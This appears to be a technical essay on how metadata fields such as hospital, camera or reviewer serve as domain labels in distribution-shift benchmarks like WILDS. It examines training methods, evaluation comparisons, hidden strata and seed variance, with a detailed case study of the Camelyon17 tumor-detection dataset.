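# Hospitals, cameras, countries and users as domain labels in distribution shift benchmarks

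## How a metadata field becomes a domain label

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data on which people later run it. A model that scores well on new examples of its training data can lose much of its accuracy after a shift. Researchers measure that loss with benchmarks made from real collections, such as tissue slides from several hospitals, satellite images of many countries, or reviews by thousands of shoppers. The people who build these benchmarks seldom have a description of how the parts of a collection differ, but they do have metadata, the recorded facts about how someone collected each example. They therefore sort the data by a metadata field such as the hospital, the country or the user. This takes little work and resembles the way people deploy models, but it relies on a guess that the chosen field marks the differences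 that affect the model's accuracy.

Take wildlife photographs. Ecologists leave cameras in the field, where heat or motion sets off the shutter, and train a classifier to name the animal in each picture. Every file carries the identity of its camera. For one benchmark dataset, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, took 203,029 such photographs from 323 cameras and assigned the cameras at random, 243 to training, 32 to validation and 48 to testing. David, Kundaje and colleagues, in *A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts*, the slides that accompany the benchmark, open with the result: a standard classifier scored 47.0 on new pictures from its training cameras and 31.0 on pictures from new cameras. (The measure is macro F1, a score computed for each species and then averaged, so that rare animals count as much as common ones.)

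A domain here is a set of examples that share one metadata value and that researchers treat as samples from one distribution. The shared value, such as "camera 245", is the domain label. Domain generalization means training on some domains to do well on unseen ones, such as new cameras. Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups that were all present in training. It occurs, for example, when someone trains a land-use classifier mostly on satellite images of the Americas, with a few from Africa, and then uses it in Africa.

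The definition ties a metadata value to a distribution, though the two need not go together. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines the domain as the joint distribution of inputs and labels, which nobody observes, and treats metadata as partial information about it. The paper traces domain generalization to 2011 work by Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott on flow cytometry, a technique for sorting cells. In that work, the classifier received the unlabeled measurements of the new domain as well as the case to classify. Most later research dropped the unlabeled measurements and kept only the training domains, and the benchmarks came to use the metadata value in place of the distribution.

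### The WILDS formulation

WILDS, published in 2021, collects ten datasets under one formulation. Each example is a triple $(x, y, d)$ of input, label and domain, and each domain $d$ has a fixed distribution $P_d$. The training and test distributions are mixtures of the same list of domains with different weights:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d.$$

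The weight $q_d$ is the share of domain $d$ in the training or test distribution, and a weight of zero removes the domain. In domain generalization, no domain has a positive weight in both training and test, and the usual score is the average over the test distribution. In subpopulation shift, every test domain also has a positive weight in training, and the usual score is that of the worst domain. Several datasets combine the two. FMoW, a set of satellite images, has test images from later years than its training images. Its score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions, all of which appear in training.

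In this formulation, only the weights change between training and test. Each $P_d$ is fixed, and the notation has no term for variation within it. A hospital that replaces its scanner halfway through data collection therefore still counts as one distribution.

Koh and colleagues used these fields:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Field that defines the domain | Domains | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
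| iWildCam | animal species | camera | 323 | domain generalization |
| Camelyon17 | tumor in a tissue patch | hospital | 5 | domain generalization |
| RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells | experimental batch | 51 | domain generalization |
| OGB-MolPCBA | assay results of a molecule | scaffold (structural family) | 120,084 | domain generalization |
| GlobalWheat | position of wheat heads | imaging session | 47 | domain generalization |
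| CivilComments | toxicity of a comment | demographic group mentioned | 16 | subpopulation shift |
| FMoW | land use | year and region | 16 × 5 | both |
| PovertyMap | asset wealth | country and urban or rural | 23 × 2 | both |
| Amazon | star rating | reviewer | 2,586 | both |
| Py150 | next piece of code | code repository | 8,421 | both |

The Amazon count comes from the benchmark's overview; the dataset's own description gives 5,008 reviewers in the training set alone. A molecule's scaffold follows from its structure, and the groups a comment mentions are part of its content, so these two fields are not records of collection in the usual sense.

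A metadata field can be used to split the data, group examples during training, or score the model, and one dataset may use different fields for each purpose. In GlobalWheat, a domain is an imaging session (one place, time and sensor), but the data is split by country, with 18 sessions from five countries in training. PovertyMap is also split by country, but models are scored on their results for urban or rural areas, whichever are worse. In the software, the choice of field is a setting. The default configuration that Meerkat, a Python data library, copied from the WILDS code has separate options for the split scheme and the fields to group by, and leaves both empty.

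### The case for metadata labels

People who favor metadata labels first point out that they take little work to obtain. Hospitals already record which slides are theirs and cameras stamp their pictures, so the label exists before anyone plans a benchmark, and no expert has to look through the data to decide what kinds of shift it contains. This holds better for some fields than for others. Koh and colleagues note that a developer might have demographic information for only some of the training users.

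Using a recorded value also means that every laboratory works with the same groups. According to its *get started* page, the WILDS package downloads, processes and splits each dataset automatically and standardizes the evaluation. In the code that David and colleagues present, each batch contains inputs, labels and metadata. Researchers can compare a new training method with older ones without defining new groups, which they might be tempted to choose in the method's favor.

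Koh and colleagues' main argument for treating hospitals or cameras as domains is that people actually deploy models to new ones. Patient records and household surveys are expensive to gather in each new place, and new users and new cameras keep arriving. By contrast, they consider it unrealistic to train a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and test it only at night, because any serious driving dataset would contain both. Earlier benchmarks often manufactured their shifts, by recoloring handwritten digits or by training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Such datasets isolate one change and suit controlled study, but robustness to one kind of shift need not carry over to another. Koh and colleagues cite models that resist image corruption but still fail across datasets, and a method that helped on a standard vision dataset but consistently harmed robustness on satellite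 images.

Finally, a training method can learn from the labels. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) make this case most fully in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, using the example of a classifier that learns to recognize cows by green pasture. Suppose 80% of the cows in pictures from one country stand on grass, and 90% in pictures from another. Labeling the pictures by country reveals that the link between cows and grass varies from place to place while the shape of a cow does not, which is evidence that grass is a bad clue. Pooling and shuffling the pictures removes this evidence and leaves only the overall association between cows and grass. The makers of MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, carefully mixed writers across its training and test sets, and Arjovsky and colleagues object that "shuffling the data is something that we do, not something that Nature does".

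These arguments reappear in the three criteria Koh and colleagues used to choose datasets for WILDS. The split had to cause a large drop in the performance of standard models. The split and the measure of success had to come from a real use and be chosen with experts in the field. The dataset also had to offer "potential leverage", meaning training data from several domains, with the labels attached, so that a better method could conceivably close the gap. The first criterion excluded real shifts that caused little harm, so the drops in WILDS do not estimate how much a change of hospital or camera usually lowers performance.

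### Where four training methods use the label

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is ordinary training. It picks the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss over all $n$ training examples,

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

and the domain label appears nowhere in it. A camera with 8,000 pictures simply counts 8,000 times as much as a camera with one. Metadata still has a faint influence in WILDS, because Koh and colleagues decide when to stop training, and which settings to keep, by performance on a validation set that usually comes from domains outside the training set.

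CORAL, short for correlation alignment, adds a penalty when the features that a network computes are distributed differently in different domains. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed it for one labeled source domain and one unlabeled target domain. With $C_S$ and $C_T$ as the covariance matrices of $k$ network features in the two domains, the penalty is

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4k^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2,$$

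the sum of the squared differences between the matrices' entries, scaled by the number of features. A network could bring this to zero by mapping every image to the same point, so Sun and Saenko train on the penalty and the classification loss together. The WILDS version has no target data to align with. It compares feature means and covariances among the training domains, and the domain label determines which examples enter which matrix. The later WILDS 2.0 update, which *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* describes, added unlabeled examples, some of them from the target domains, and so restored something closer to the original problem.

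Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one and the same classifier is optimal in every domain. A small example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows what the labels contribute. A cause $X_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$; the outcome $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$; and $X_2$, an effect of $Y$, equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. One domain has $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the other $\sigma^2 = 20$. A regression of $Y$ on both variables gives $X_2$ a coefficient of $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$, which is about 0.91 in the first domain and 0.95 in the second. A regression on $X_1$ alone gives exactly 1 in both. Only the second rule survives when something disturbs $X_2$, and only someone who fits the domains separately can notice that its coefficient is the stable one. For neural networks they turn the idea into a penalty:

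$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\rVert^2 \Big].$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$, $\Phi$ is the predictor, and the gradient measures how much rescaling the predictor's output would change that loss. When the gradient is zero in every domain, no small rescaling would improve the fit in any of them. The domain label determines which $R^e$ each example counts toward.

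IRM needs enough training domains to separate unstable features from stable ones. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, in a linear model, the IRM solution relies on the unstable features if the number of training domains does not exceed the number of dimensions of those features. The theorem does not cover deep networks on real images, but it gives a reason to doubt that a handful of hospitals could be enough.

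Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss of the worst group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\hat P_g$ is the training data of group $g$. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and scales each example's effect on the model by the weight of its group. It does little for a network that fits its training data perfectly, since every group's training loss is then near zero. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, ERM and Group DRO under default settings both reached 41.1% on the worst group. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevents a perfect fit, ERM reached 37.8% and Group DRO 86.7%. Koh and colleagues prevent the perfect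 fit in WILDS by stopping training early.

The groups in those experiments were chosen using knowledge of the mistake a model was likely to make. The task was to recognize blond hair, and few blond people in the data were men. Grouping the training pictures by both hair color and gender isolated the 1,387 blond men among 162,770 pictures. In WILDS, the same algorithm uses hospitals or cameras as groups, and it is an open question whether these groups isolate any particular mistake.

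The label also determines how batches are sampled for CORAL and IRM, which need several examples from each domain in a batch to compare domains. The WILDS code first samples a few domains and then takes eight examples from each by default, so a batch of 32 contains four domains. Every domain is equally likely to be selected, whatever its size, so CORAL and IRM give small domains more weight than ERM does. This reweighting can improve on ERM even without the methods' penalties, and Koh and colleagues attribute the two methods' gains on CivilComments to it.

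None of the four methods uses the domain label when it makes a prediction. Zhu and colleagues show that metadata at test time can lower the best achievable error only when the best rule from inputs to labels differs between domains. A single rule is plausibly best for recognizing a dog in both photographs and sketches, so metadata would not help there. In a dataset where annotators disagreed about the sentiment of the same sentences, a language model trained by ERM on the text alone reached 49.1% accuracy, as did Group DRO over annotators. Adding the annotator's demographic profile to the input raised ERM's accuracy to 90.5%.

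### When the test domain is simply harder

Researchers usually show that a shift hurts performance by comparing a model's in-distribution (ID) score, on test data from the same distribution as the training data, with its out-of-distribution (OOD) score, on test data from a different one. Koh and colleagues warn that the gap between the two can mislead. In GlobalWheat, the training images come from Europe and many test images come from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are hard to pick out. If the test regions are the dense ones, even a model trained on images from those regions will score low there.

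Write $A(P \to Q)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on distribution $P$ and tested on $Q$. The gap that people most often report then splits into two parts:

$$A(\text{train}\to\text{train}) - A(\text{train}\to\text{test}) = \underbrace{A(\text{train}\to\text{train}) - A(\text{test}\to\text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{A(\text{test}\to\text{test}) - A(\text{train}\to\text{test})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}.$$

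Suppose a model has 90% accuracy at the hospitals it was trained on and 80% at a new one, where a model trained on the new hospital's own slides would reach 83%. Seven points of the ten-point drop are then due to the new hospital's slides being harder to classify, and the other three are due to distribution shift.

A test-to-test comparison measures the second part directly, by training one model on the test domains and another on the training domains, then evaluating both on the same test examples. A fair comparison needs as much labeled data from the test domains as from the training domains. No WILDS dataset has that much, because the training sets hold most of the data, so Koh and colleagues did not use this comparison for any of them.

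For RxRx1, GlobalWheat, FMoW and PovertyMap, WILDS instead uses a mixed-to-test comparison. It replaces part of the training set with a similar number of examples from the test domains, then tests on the remaining test-domain examples. Both models are tested on the same distribution, so differences in test difficulty largely cancel. However, the mixed model has to fit both kinds of domain at once and may do worse on the test domains than a model trained only on those domains. The comparison would then understate the performance drop caused by the shift.

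A train-to-train comparison is the easiest to run because it needs only one model and some held-out data from the training domains, but it doesn't control for differences in difficulty between the training and test domains. Koh and colleagues justify using it when many domains, such as cameras or code repositories, are randomly divided between training and test, because the two sets should then be about equally hard. The main results for Camelyon17 also use it, but five hospitals are too few for that justification to apply. For CivilComments and Amazon, average performance is compared with performance on the worst-served groups or users, which also leaves difficulty uncontrolled. The comparison for the molecule dataset uses a random split of all the data.

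### Strata inside a domain

A fair ID comparison can still leave open what has shifted. Domains contain strata, distinct groups of cases inside a class or a domain, whether or not anyone has labeled them. Small and large tumors are an example. If $\pi_{d,s}$ is the share of stratum $s$ in domain $d$, and $P_{d,s}$ is the distribution of its cases there, then

$$P_d = \sum_s \pi_{d,s}\, P_{d,s}, \qquad A_d = \sum_s \pi_{d,s}\, a_{d,s},$$

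where $a_{d,s}$ is the model's accuracy on that stratum in that domain. The accuracy of a domain is the weighted average of its stratum accuracies, and the weights belong to the domain, whatever the model does.

Suppose a model is right on 95% of stratum A and 60% of stratum B, in both of two hospitals. The first hospital has 90% A cases and 10% B cases, and the second has 60% and 40%:

$$A_1 = 0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 60 = 91.5, \qquad A_2 = 0.6 \times 95 + 0.4 \times 60 = 81.$$

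A benchmark with hospitals as domains would report a gap of 10.5 points. Yet the model treats an A case in the second hospital exactly as well as an A case in the first, and the same goes for B. The whole gap comes from the mix: 30 percentage points more of the cases belong to a stratum on which accuracy is 35 points lower. In general the difference between two domains has a part due to the mix and a part due to changes within strata,

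$$A_1 - A_2 = \sum_s (\pi_{1,s} - \pi_{2,s})\, a_{1,s} + \sum_s \pi_{2,s}\,(a_{1,s} - a_{2,s}),$$

and here the second sum is zero. Someone with stratum labels can compute both sums. Someone with only hospital labels gets the total.

A test-to-test comparison would not settle the matter either. If B cases are hard for any model, a model trained at the second hospital also scores about 81%, and the comparison correctly shows that difficulty explains the gap. But B may be hard only because the first hospital supplied so few examples of it. A model trained at the second hospital would then do better on B, and the comparison would show a real performance loss from shift. That loss would have nothing to do with scanners or stains, and more B cases from the first hospital might remove it.

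The choice of label also changes what Group DRO does. Let both hospitals be in the training set, and let the error rate stand for the loss, 8.5% in the first hospital and 19% in the second. Group DRO moves weight to the second. All the cases in a hospital share one weight, so the 60% of its cases that belong to stratum A, where the model already does well, gain as much as the B cases. With weight $q$ on the second hospital, stratum B makes up

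$$0.1\,(1-q) + 0.4\,q = 0.1 + 0.3\,q$$

of the effective training data. Its share cannot exceed 40%, even when the first hospital counts for nothing. If the strata were the groups, the share could rise to 100%. This follows from how Sagawa and colleagues set up the problem, since the test distributions that Group DRO guards against are exactly the mixtures of the groups it receives, and no mixture of these two hospitals consists mostly of B cases.

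An imperfect label can still give much of the benefit of the right one if it closely follows the stratum. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of the gender label. They added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, and crossed these five attributes with hair color to make 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender label and 37.8% for ERM. However, lipstick divides celebrity photographs nearly as gender does, whereas the hospital label is a much weaker proxy when B cases make up 40% of one hospital's data and 10% of another's.

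CORAL has a different problem with the same two hospitals. Features that tell A cases from B cases will have different means and covariances at each hospital because the mix of cases differs, and CORAL's penalty pushes the network to drop or distort those features. Arjovsky and colleagues argue more generally that matching feature distributions across domains enforces the wrong invariance when the true causes of the label are more common in one domain than in another.

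Hidden stratification is the presence of unlabeled strata on which a model performs very differently from its average, and it need not produce any gap between domains. If two hospitals both have 75% of their cases in stratum A and 25% in stratum B, a model that is right on 95% of A cases and 60% of B cases scores 86.25% at each hospital. Group DRO with hospital labels then has no basis for moving weight from one hospital to the other, and the model still gets 40% of the B cases wrong at both.

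## Hospitals as domains: tumor detection in Camelyon17

Camelyon17 is a WILDS dataset whose domains are five hospitals in the Netherlands. The task is to decide whether a small image patch of lymph node tissue contains breast cancer that has spread there. In the 2021 baselines, a network trained the ordinary way was right on 70.3% of the patches from the test hospital, where guessing would get 50%. None of the three methods that use hospital labels did better. All 85,054 test patches come from ten slides at one hospital, which limits what anyone can conclude from the score.

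### From 50 slides to 455,954 patches

The slides come from the CAMELYON17 challenge, a competition to determine the stage of each patient's cancer from lymph node slides. Pathologists outlined the tumors on only 50 of the 1,000 slides, ten from each hospital, and Koh and colleagues used those 50 for WILDS. The competition's training and test sets both included slides from all five hospitals. Koh and colleagues introduced the distribution shift by dividing the slides by hospital instead.

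A whole slide is roughly 10,000 by 20,000 pixels, too large to feed to a network. Koh and colleagues reduced the resolution by a factor of four and cut each slide into overlapping patches 96 pixels wide, moving 32 pixels at a time. A patch is labeled as tumor if its central square, 32 pixels wide, contains at least one tumor pixel, and as normal if that square contains no tumor and at least 20% normal tissue. They kept nearly every tumor patch and drew normal patches at random until each hospital had equal numbers of each.

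| Part of the split | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3 | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | the same 3 | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | 1 | 10 | 34,904 |
| OOD test | 1 | 10 | 85,054 |

Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. They provide no in-distribution test set because they could not think of a practical situation in which someone would have labels for only a random sample of the patches on a slide.

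One of the five "hospitals" in Camelyon17 is a laboratory. *nnMIL* (2025), a paper on classifying whole slides, lists the centers as Radboud University Medical Center and Canisius-Wilhelmina Hospital in Nijmegen, University Medical Center Utrecht, Rijnstate Hospital in Arnhem, and the Laboratory of Pathology East-Netherlands in Hengelo. According to Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, the two Nijmegen hospitals and Rijnstate all used the same scanner model, while Utrecht and Hengelo each used a different one, so the five domain labels cover only three scanner models. The WILDS files identify the hospitals only by number, and Siddique, Siddique and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Field for Histopathology*, note that no authenticated key links the numbers to names. The labels alone are therefore not enough to determine whether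 the test hospital shares a scanner model with the training hospitals.

### An order that turned over

For the baselines, Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch. They ran each method with ten random seeds. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over seeds in parentheses.

| Method | ID validation | Validation hospital | Test hospital |
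|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2 (5.2) | 84.9 (3.1) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7 (5.2) | 85.5 (2.2) | 68.4 (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6 (7.7) | 86.2 (1.4) | 64.2 (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4 (3.6) | 86.2 (1.4) | 59.5 (7.7) |

ERM scores lowest at the validation hospital and highest at the test hospital. CORAL ties for first at the validation hospital but comes last at the test hospital, and the other two methods also swap order. A researcher would therefore have recommended CORAL or IRM based on the validation hospital alone, but ERM based on the test hospital alone.

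This result calls for caution because the scores at the validation hospital span only 1.3 points. The standard error of the difference between ERM and CORAL there is $\sqrt{(3.1^2 + 1.4^2)/10} \approx 1.1$ points, so seed noise alone could produce a gap of about this size. Koh and colleagues also selected models and settings on this hospital, which raises every method's score there and brings the scores closer together, but leaves the scores at the test hospital free to vary. For CORAL and IRM, the search selected the weakest penalties it included, so stronger penalties did not help even at the validation hospital. Scores at the validation hospital therefore could not distinguish the methods or predict the order in which the test hospital separated them.

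Results also vary between runs of a single method. Across ten ERM models that differ only in seed, accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.4 points at the test hospital, twice as large as at the validation hospital. Koh and colleagues note that some combinations of settings and seeds do well at both hospitals, but that no one can reliably identify them using the training and validation data. They ask anyone who submits a Camelyon17 result to run ten seeds, while three are enough for other WILDS datasets.

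### What one test hospital can support

Ten seeds deal with one kind of chance. To see which kind, let $A_{kj}$ be the accuracy of training run $j$ at test hospital $k$, and write

$$A_{kj} = \mu + h_k + s_j + e_{kj}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the method's average accuracy over all the hospitals where someone might use it, and $h_k$ is how far hospital $k$ lies above or below that average. The term $s_j$ is the luck of seed $j$ at every hospital, and $e_{kj}$ is its luck at hospital $k$ in particular. Give these three terms the variances $\sigma_H^2$, $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, and suppose they are independent. If someone tests each of $S$ runs at each of $K$ hospitals and averages everything, the variance of the result is

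$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar A) = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{KS}.$$

More seeds shrink the second and third terms. Only more hospitals shrink the first.

With one test hospital, every run includes the same $h_1$. Adding a constant doesn't change the spread of the runs, so their standard deviation of 6.4 points does not reflect $\sigma_H$. The usual estimate of between-hospital variance can't be computed either, because it divides the sum of squared deviations of the hospital means by $K-1$, which is zero here. It is also impossible to separate $h_1$ from $\mu$. ERM's 70.3% is equally consistent with a method that averages 80% across hospitals, tested on one about ten points harder than usual, and a method that averages 65%, tested on one about five points easier.

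The standard error over seeds is $6.4/\sqrt{10} \approx 2.0$ points, which is a fair error bar for ERM's accuracy at this one hospital but could be far too small for $\mu$. If accuracy varied across hospitals with a standard deviation of ten points, the standard error for $\mu$ would be $\sqrt{100 + 4.1} \approx 10.2$ points, and going from ten seeds to a thousand would only reduce it to 10.0.

Comparing two methods helps somewhat, because a hospital that is equally hard for both drops out of the difference. Take ERM and CORAL. They are 10.8 points apart at the test hospital, and the standard error over seeds is

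$$\sqrt{\frac{6.4^2 + 7.7^2}{10}} \approx 3.2,$$

so the difference is about 3.4 standard errors. Luck with seeds is an unlikely explanation. With these settings, ERM really does beat CORAL at this hospital.

None of this carries over to a sixth hospital. The comparison there depends on how much the difference between the methods varies between hospitals, and one hospital is not enough to estimate that either. The only other evidence in the table is from the validation hospital, where CORAL leads by 1.3 points. Suppose the two hospitals are random draws from the same population, with normally distributed differences. The mean difference is 4.8 points in ERM's favor, with a standard deviation of 8.6. With two observations, the 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors to each side, from about −72 to +82 points. If the standard deviation of 8.6 is accurate, ten test hospitals would narrow the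 interval to about 6 points either way, and twenty to about 4.

Even that calculation is too favorable, because neither hospital was chosen at random. Koh and colleagues used one for model selection and chose the other as the test hospital because its images look unusual. If unusual-looking images are harder to classify, the test score understates how well the method works at a typical hospital.

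Two papers from 2026 report results for both held-out hospitals without using either one to choose the model. One of them, *TRANSFER CALIBRATED PREDICTION POWERED INFERENCE* (Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues, 2026), estimates how common tumor patches are at a new hospital from a model's predictions and a few labels. Its DenseNet-121 had 96.6% accuracy on in-distribution data, 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at the other. The baselines five years earlier used the same network and the same three training hospitals, and accuracy still differs by 11 points between the two held-out hospitals.

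Siddique and colleagues trained a residual network and a small vision transformer from scratch and averaged the predictions of three seeds. The transformer had 76.1% accuracy at the WILDS validation hospital and 67.3% at the test hospital, which resembles the older pattern. The residual network had 58.9% and 67.6%, so it found the "distinctive" test hospital easier. A hospital's difficulty depends partly on the model, so using a single term $h_k$ for all methods is a simplification.

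The models in both papers err toward missing tumors. At the test hospital, the residual network correctly classified 44.5% of the tumor patches and 90.7% of the normal ones. The DenseNet of Vadlamani and colleagues estimated that 34% of the held-out patches contained tumor, when the true share was 50%. Missing tumors is the worse error for a screening tool, and an average accuracy of 67% does not show this imbalance.

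### Slides as strata

In Camelyon17, a hospital's accuracy is an average over its slides. WILDS provides the slide number of every patch, though the baseline methods ignore it. All patches on a slide come from the same section of one lymph node and were stained and scanned together.

Koh and colleagues moved one randomly chosen slide of the test hospital's ten into the training set and tested on the remaining nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The slide held about 6% of the test patches, or roughly 5,000, so moving it enlarged the training set by less than 2%.

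This small mixed-to-test comparison suggests that the shift causes much of the loss. More slides from that hospital would probably bring a larger gain. The network may have learned the hospital's stain and scanner, which all ten slides share, or a kind of tissue that was too scarce in the training hospitals' slides, and one slide isn't enough to tell which. The standard deviation over seeds also rose from 6.3 to 9.8 points, so the extra slide helped some runs much more than others. It is unknown how this result would change with a different slide, or how the main result would change with a different hospital, because only one of each was tested.

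Because Koh and colleagues kept nearly all tumor patches, slides with large tumors also contribute far more of them than slides with small ones. In *PRISM*, a benchmark of pathology models that reuses the WILDS patches, Koyun (2026) found that two or three slides per hospital hold most of the tumor patches. When Koyun tried to divide each hospital's slides into separate training, validation and test sets, the share of tumor patches ranged from 0.1% to 83%. In one hospital, it was 5.8% in the training set and 81% in the test set.

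Half of the test patches are tumor patches, so two or three slides mostly determine half of the accuracy score. A method gains several points if it happens to classify the largest tumor well, but may gain hardly any from classifying every small tumor well. Missing a small tumor affects the average over patches in the same way as making a few stray errors inside a large one.

Siddique and colleagues estimated the resulting uncertainty by resampling patients with replacement, keeping each patient's patches together, and recomputing the score 2,000 times. The test hospital's ten slides come from nine patients, and the validation hospital's ten come from eight. The score was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random tumor patch above a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. The residual network's AUROC was 0.77 at the test hospital (95% interval 0.50 to 0.85) and 0.74 at the validation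 hospital (95% interval 0.39 to 0.87).

If the 85,054 patches were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of only 0.16 points. But they come from so few patients that the model's true accuracy could be anywhere from useless to decent. The resampling also covers only the patients in one hospital, so it leaves out the variance between hospitals, which adds to the uncertainty.

Siddique and colleagues wrote the paper to promote their own model, Evidence Field, which reached an AUROC of 0.95 at the test hospital (interval 0.91 to 0.96). The comparison favors their model because they tried four training objectives for it and one for each competitor, and they had examined both held-out hospitals in earlier work. The narrow interval is still informative. Even with only nine patients, the interval is wide only if a model's success varies from patient to patient.

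### Equal in distribution, anywhere from 50% to 95% outside it

On many datasets, ID accuracy predicts OOD accuracy well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained about 3,000 varied models and plotted their OOD accuracy against their ID accuracy. For most shifts, the points fell close to a line. On FMoW's satellite images, for example, the line explained 98% of the variance in OOD accuracy ($R^2 = 0.98$, after a transformation that stretches the ends of the scale).

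Camelyon17 was one of the exceptions. Among models with 95% in-distribution (ID) accuracy, accuracy at the test hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to about 95%. The linear fit between ID accuracy and test-hospital accuracy had an $R^2$ of 0.40.

Seed variance was the obvious possible explanation, so Miller and colleagues trained every model ten times and averaged the accuracies. The $R^2$ was then 0.39. This finding is separate from the large seed variance in the WILDS baselines and compatible with it. Seeds move the result of a single run by several points, but networks of different design still differ widely at the test hospital after averaging over seeds. A comparison that runs ten seeds of one network therefore misses the variation due to architecture.

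They then tried to remove the scatter in other ways:

| What changed | $R^2$, single runs | $R^2$, average of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Stopping early on the validation hospital | – | 0.46 |
| Stopping early on ID validation data | – | 0.77 |
| Starting from a network trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Randomly altering colors to imitate stain differences | 0.77 | 0.95 |

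Altering the colors helped most. It also raised average accuracy at the test hospital considerably, which supports the view that staining is a large part of the shift, but single runs still fluctuated. Because all models then reached high ID accuracy, Miller and colleagues could not tell whether weaker models would have followed the line as well. Pretraining on ordinary photographs did not improve the correlation.

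Their remaining explanation is that the patches come from few slides and resemble one another. They tested this on a different dataset, small photographs of airplanes and cats, by making distorted copies of a limited number of images per class until they had 10,000 test images. With one or two originals per class, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was weak ($R^2 = 0.66$), and with hundreds it was strong again (0.94). Doing the same to the *training* images mattered much less, with an $R^2$ of 0.89 from only two originals per class. So a test set with few independent examples can produce scatter of this kind, and the ten slides of the test hospital are a plausible cause in Camelyon17. Measuring how much of the Camelyon17 scatter they account for would require more slides.

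Networks can contain the information they need despite the scatter. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, froze one of the trained DenseNets from WILDS and retrained only the final layer, which turns its features into a decision. Ordinary training gave 68.4% at the test hospital, with almost no variation between seeds. They then trained twelve final layers at once, with a penalty that forced each to rely on different features. The best of the twelve, after some further tuning, reached 82.5% at the test hospital, and the best at the validation hospital reached 88.4%.

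These were typically two different classifiers, and finding the first required labels from the test hospital. The network had learned features that work there, but the training data didn't show which ones they were, and selecting by accuracy at a second hospital favored others. Teney and colleagues found that labels for 1% of the test hospital's patches would be enough to choose well, as accuracy on that sample had a correlation of 0.999 with accuracy on the rest. That is under a thousand patches, but if the sample has to cover all ten slides, a pathologist must look at every slide.

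### Hospital signatures in newer models

Work before the 2021 baselines had already traced most of the variation between these hospitals to staining, and had closed the performance gap on a variant of the dataset by altering colors during training. The baselines therefore do not estimate what a careful pathology laboratory could achieve. For this reason, WILDS keeps two leaderboards. One bans color-specific techniques and pretrained networks to test general-purpose methods, and the other allows everything.

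The losses are smaller outside the first leaderboard. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, trained four standard networks on four of the hospitals and tested them on the fifth. AUROC fell by 7% on average. Retraining on images altered to imitate differences in staining and tissue preparation recovered up to 15% of the lost accuracy.

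The larger change since 2021 is the pathology foundation model, a large network that learns from many unlabeled slides and turns any patch into a list of features. A user then trains only a small classifier on top. The features still reveal where a slide came from, even when the model has seen slides from many places. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten such models and found that all of them strongly encode the medical center. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate cancer, summarizes the result: a classifier could predict the center with 93–99% accuracy from the features of all but one model. The mistakes in diagnosis arose because images from the same center lay close together in the feature space even when their diagnoses differed.

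The same work introduced a robustness index, which compares how many of an image's 50 nearest neighbors in feature space have the same cancer type and how many come from the same center. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1, meaning that cancer type outweighed center.

A later, larger study, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (2026), covers 20 models and uses datasets that balance diagnoses across centers. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* gives the models' scores as 0.463 to 0.877 on a revised index, with no model fully robust. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Standardizing the stain and then correcting the features for center reduced but did not eliminate the losses across centers.

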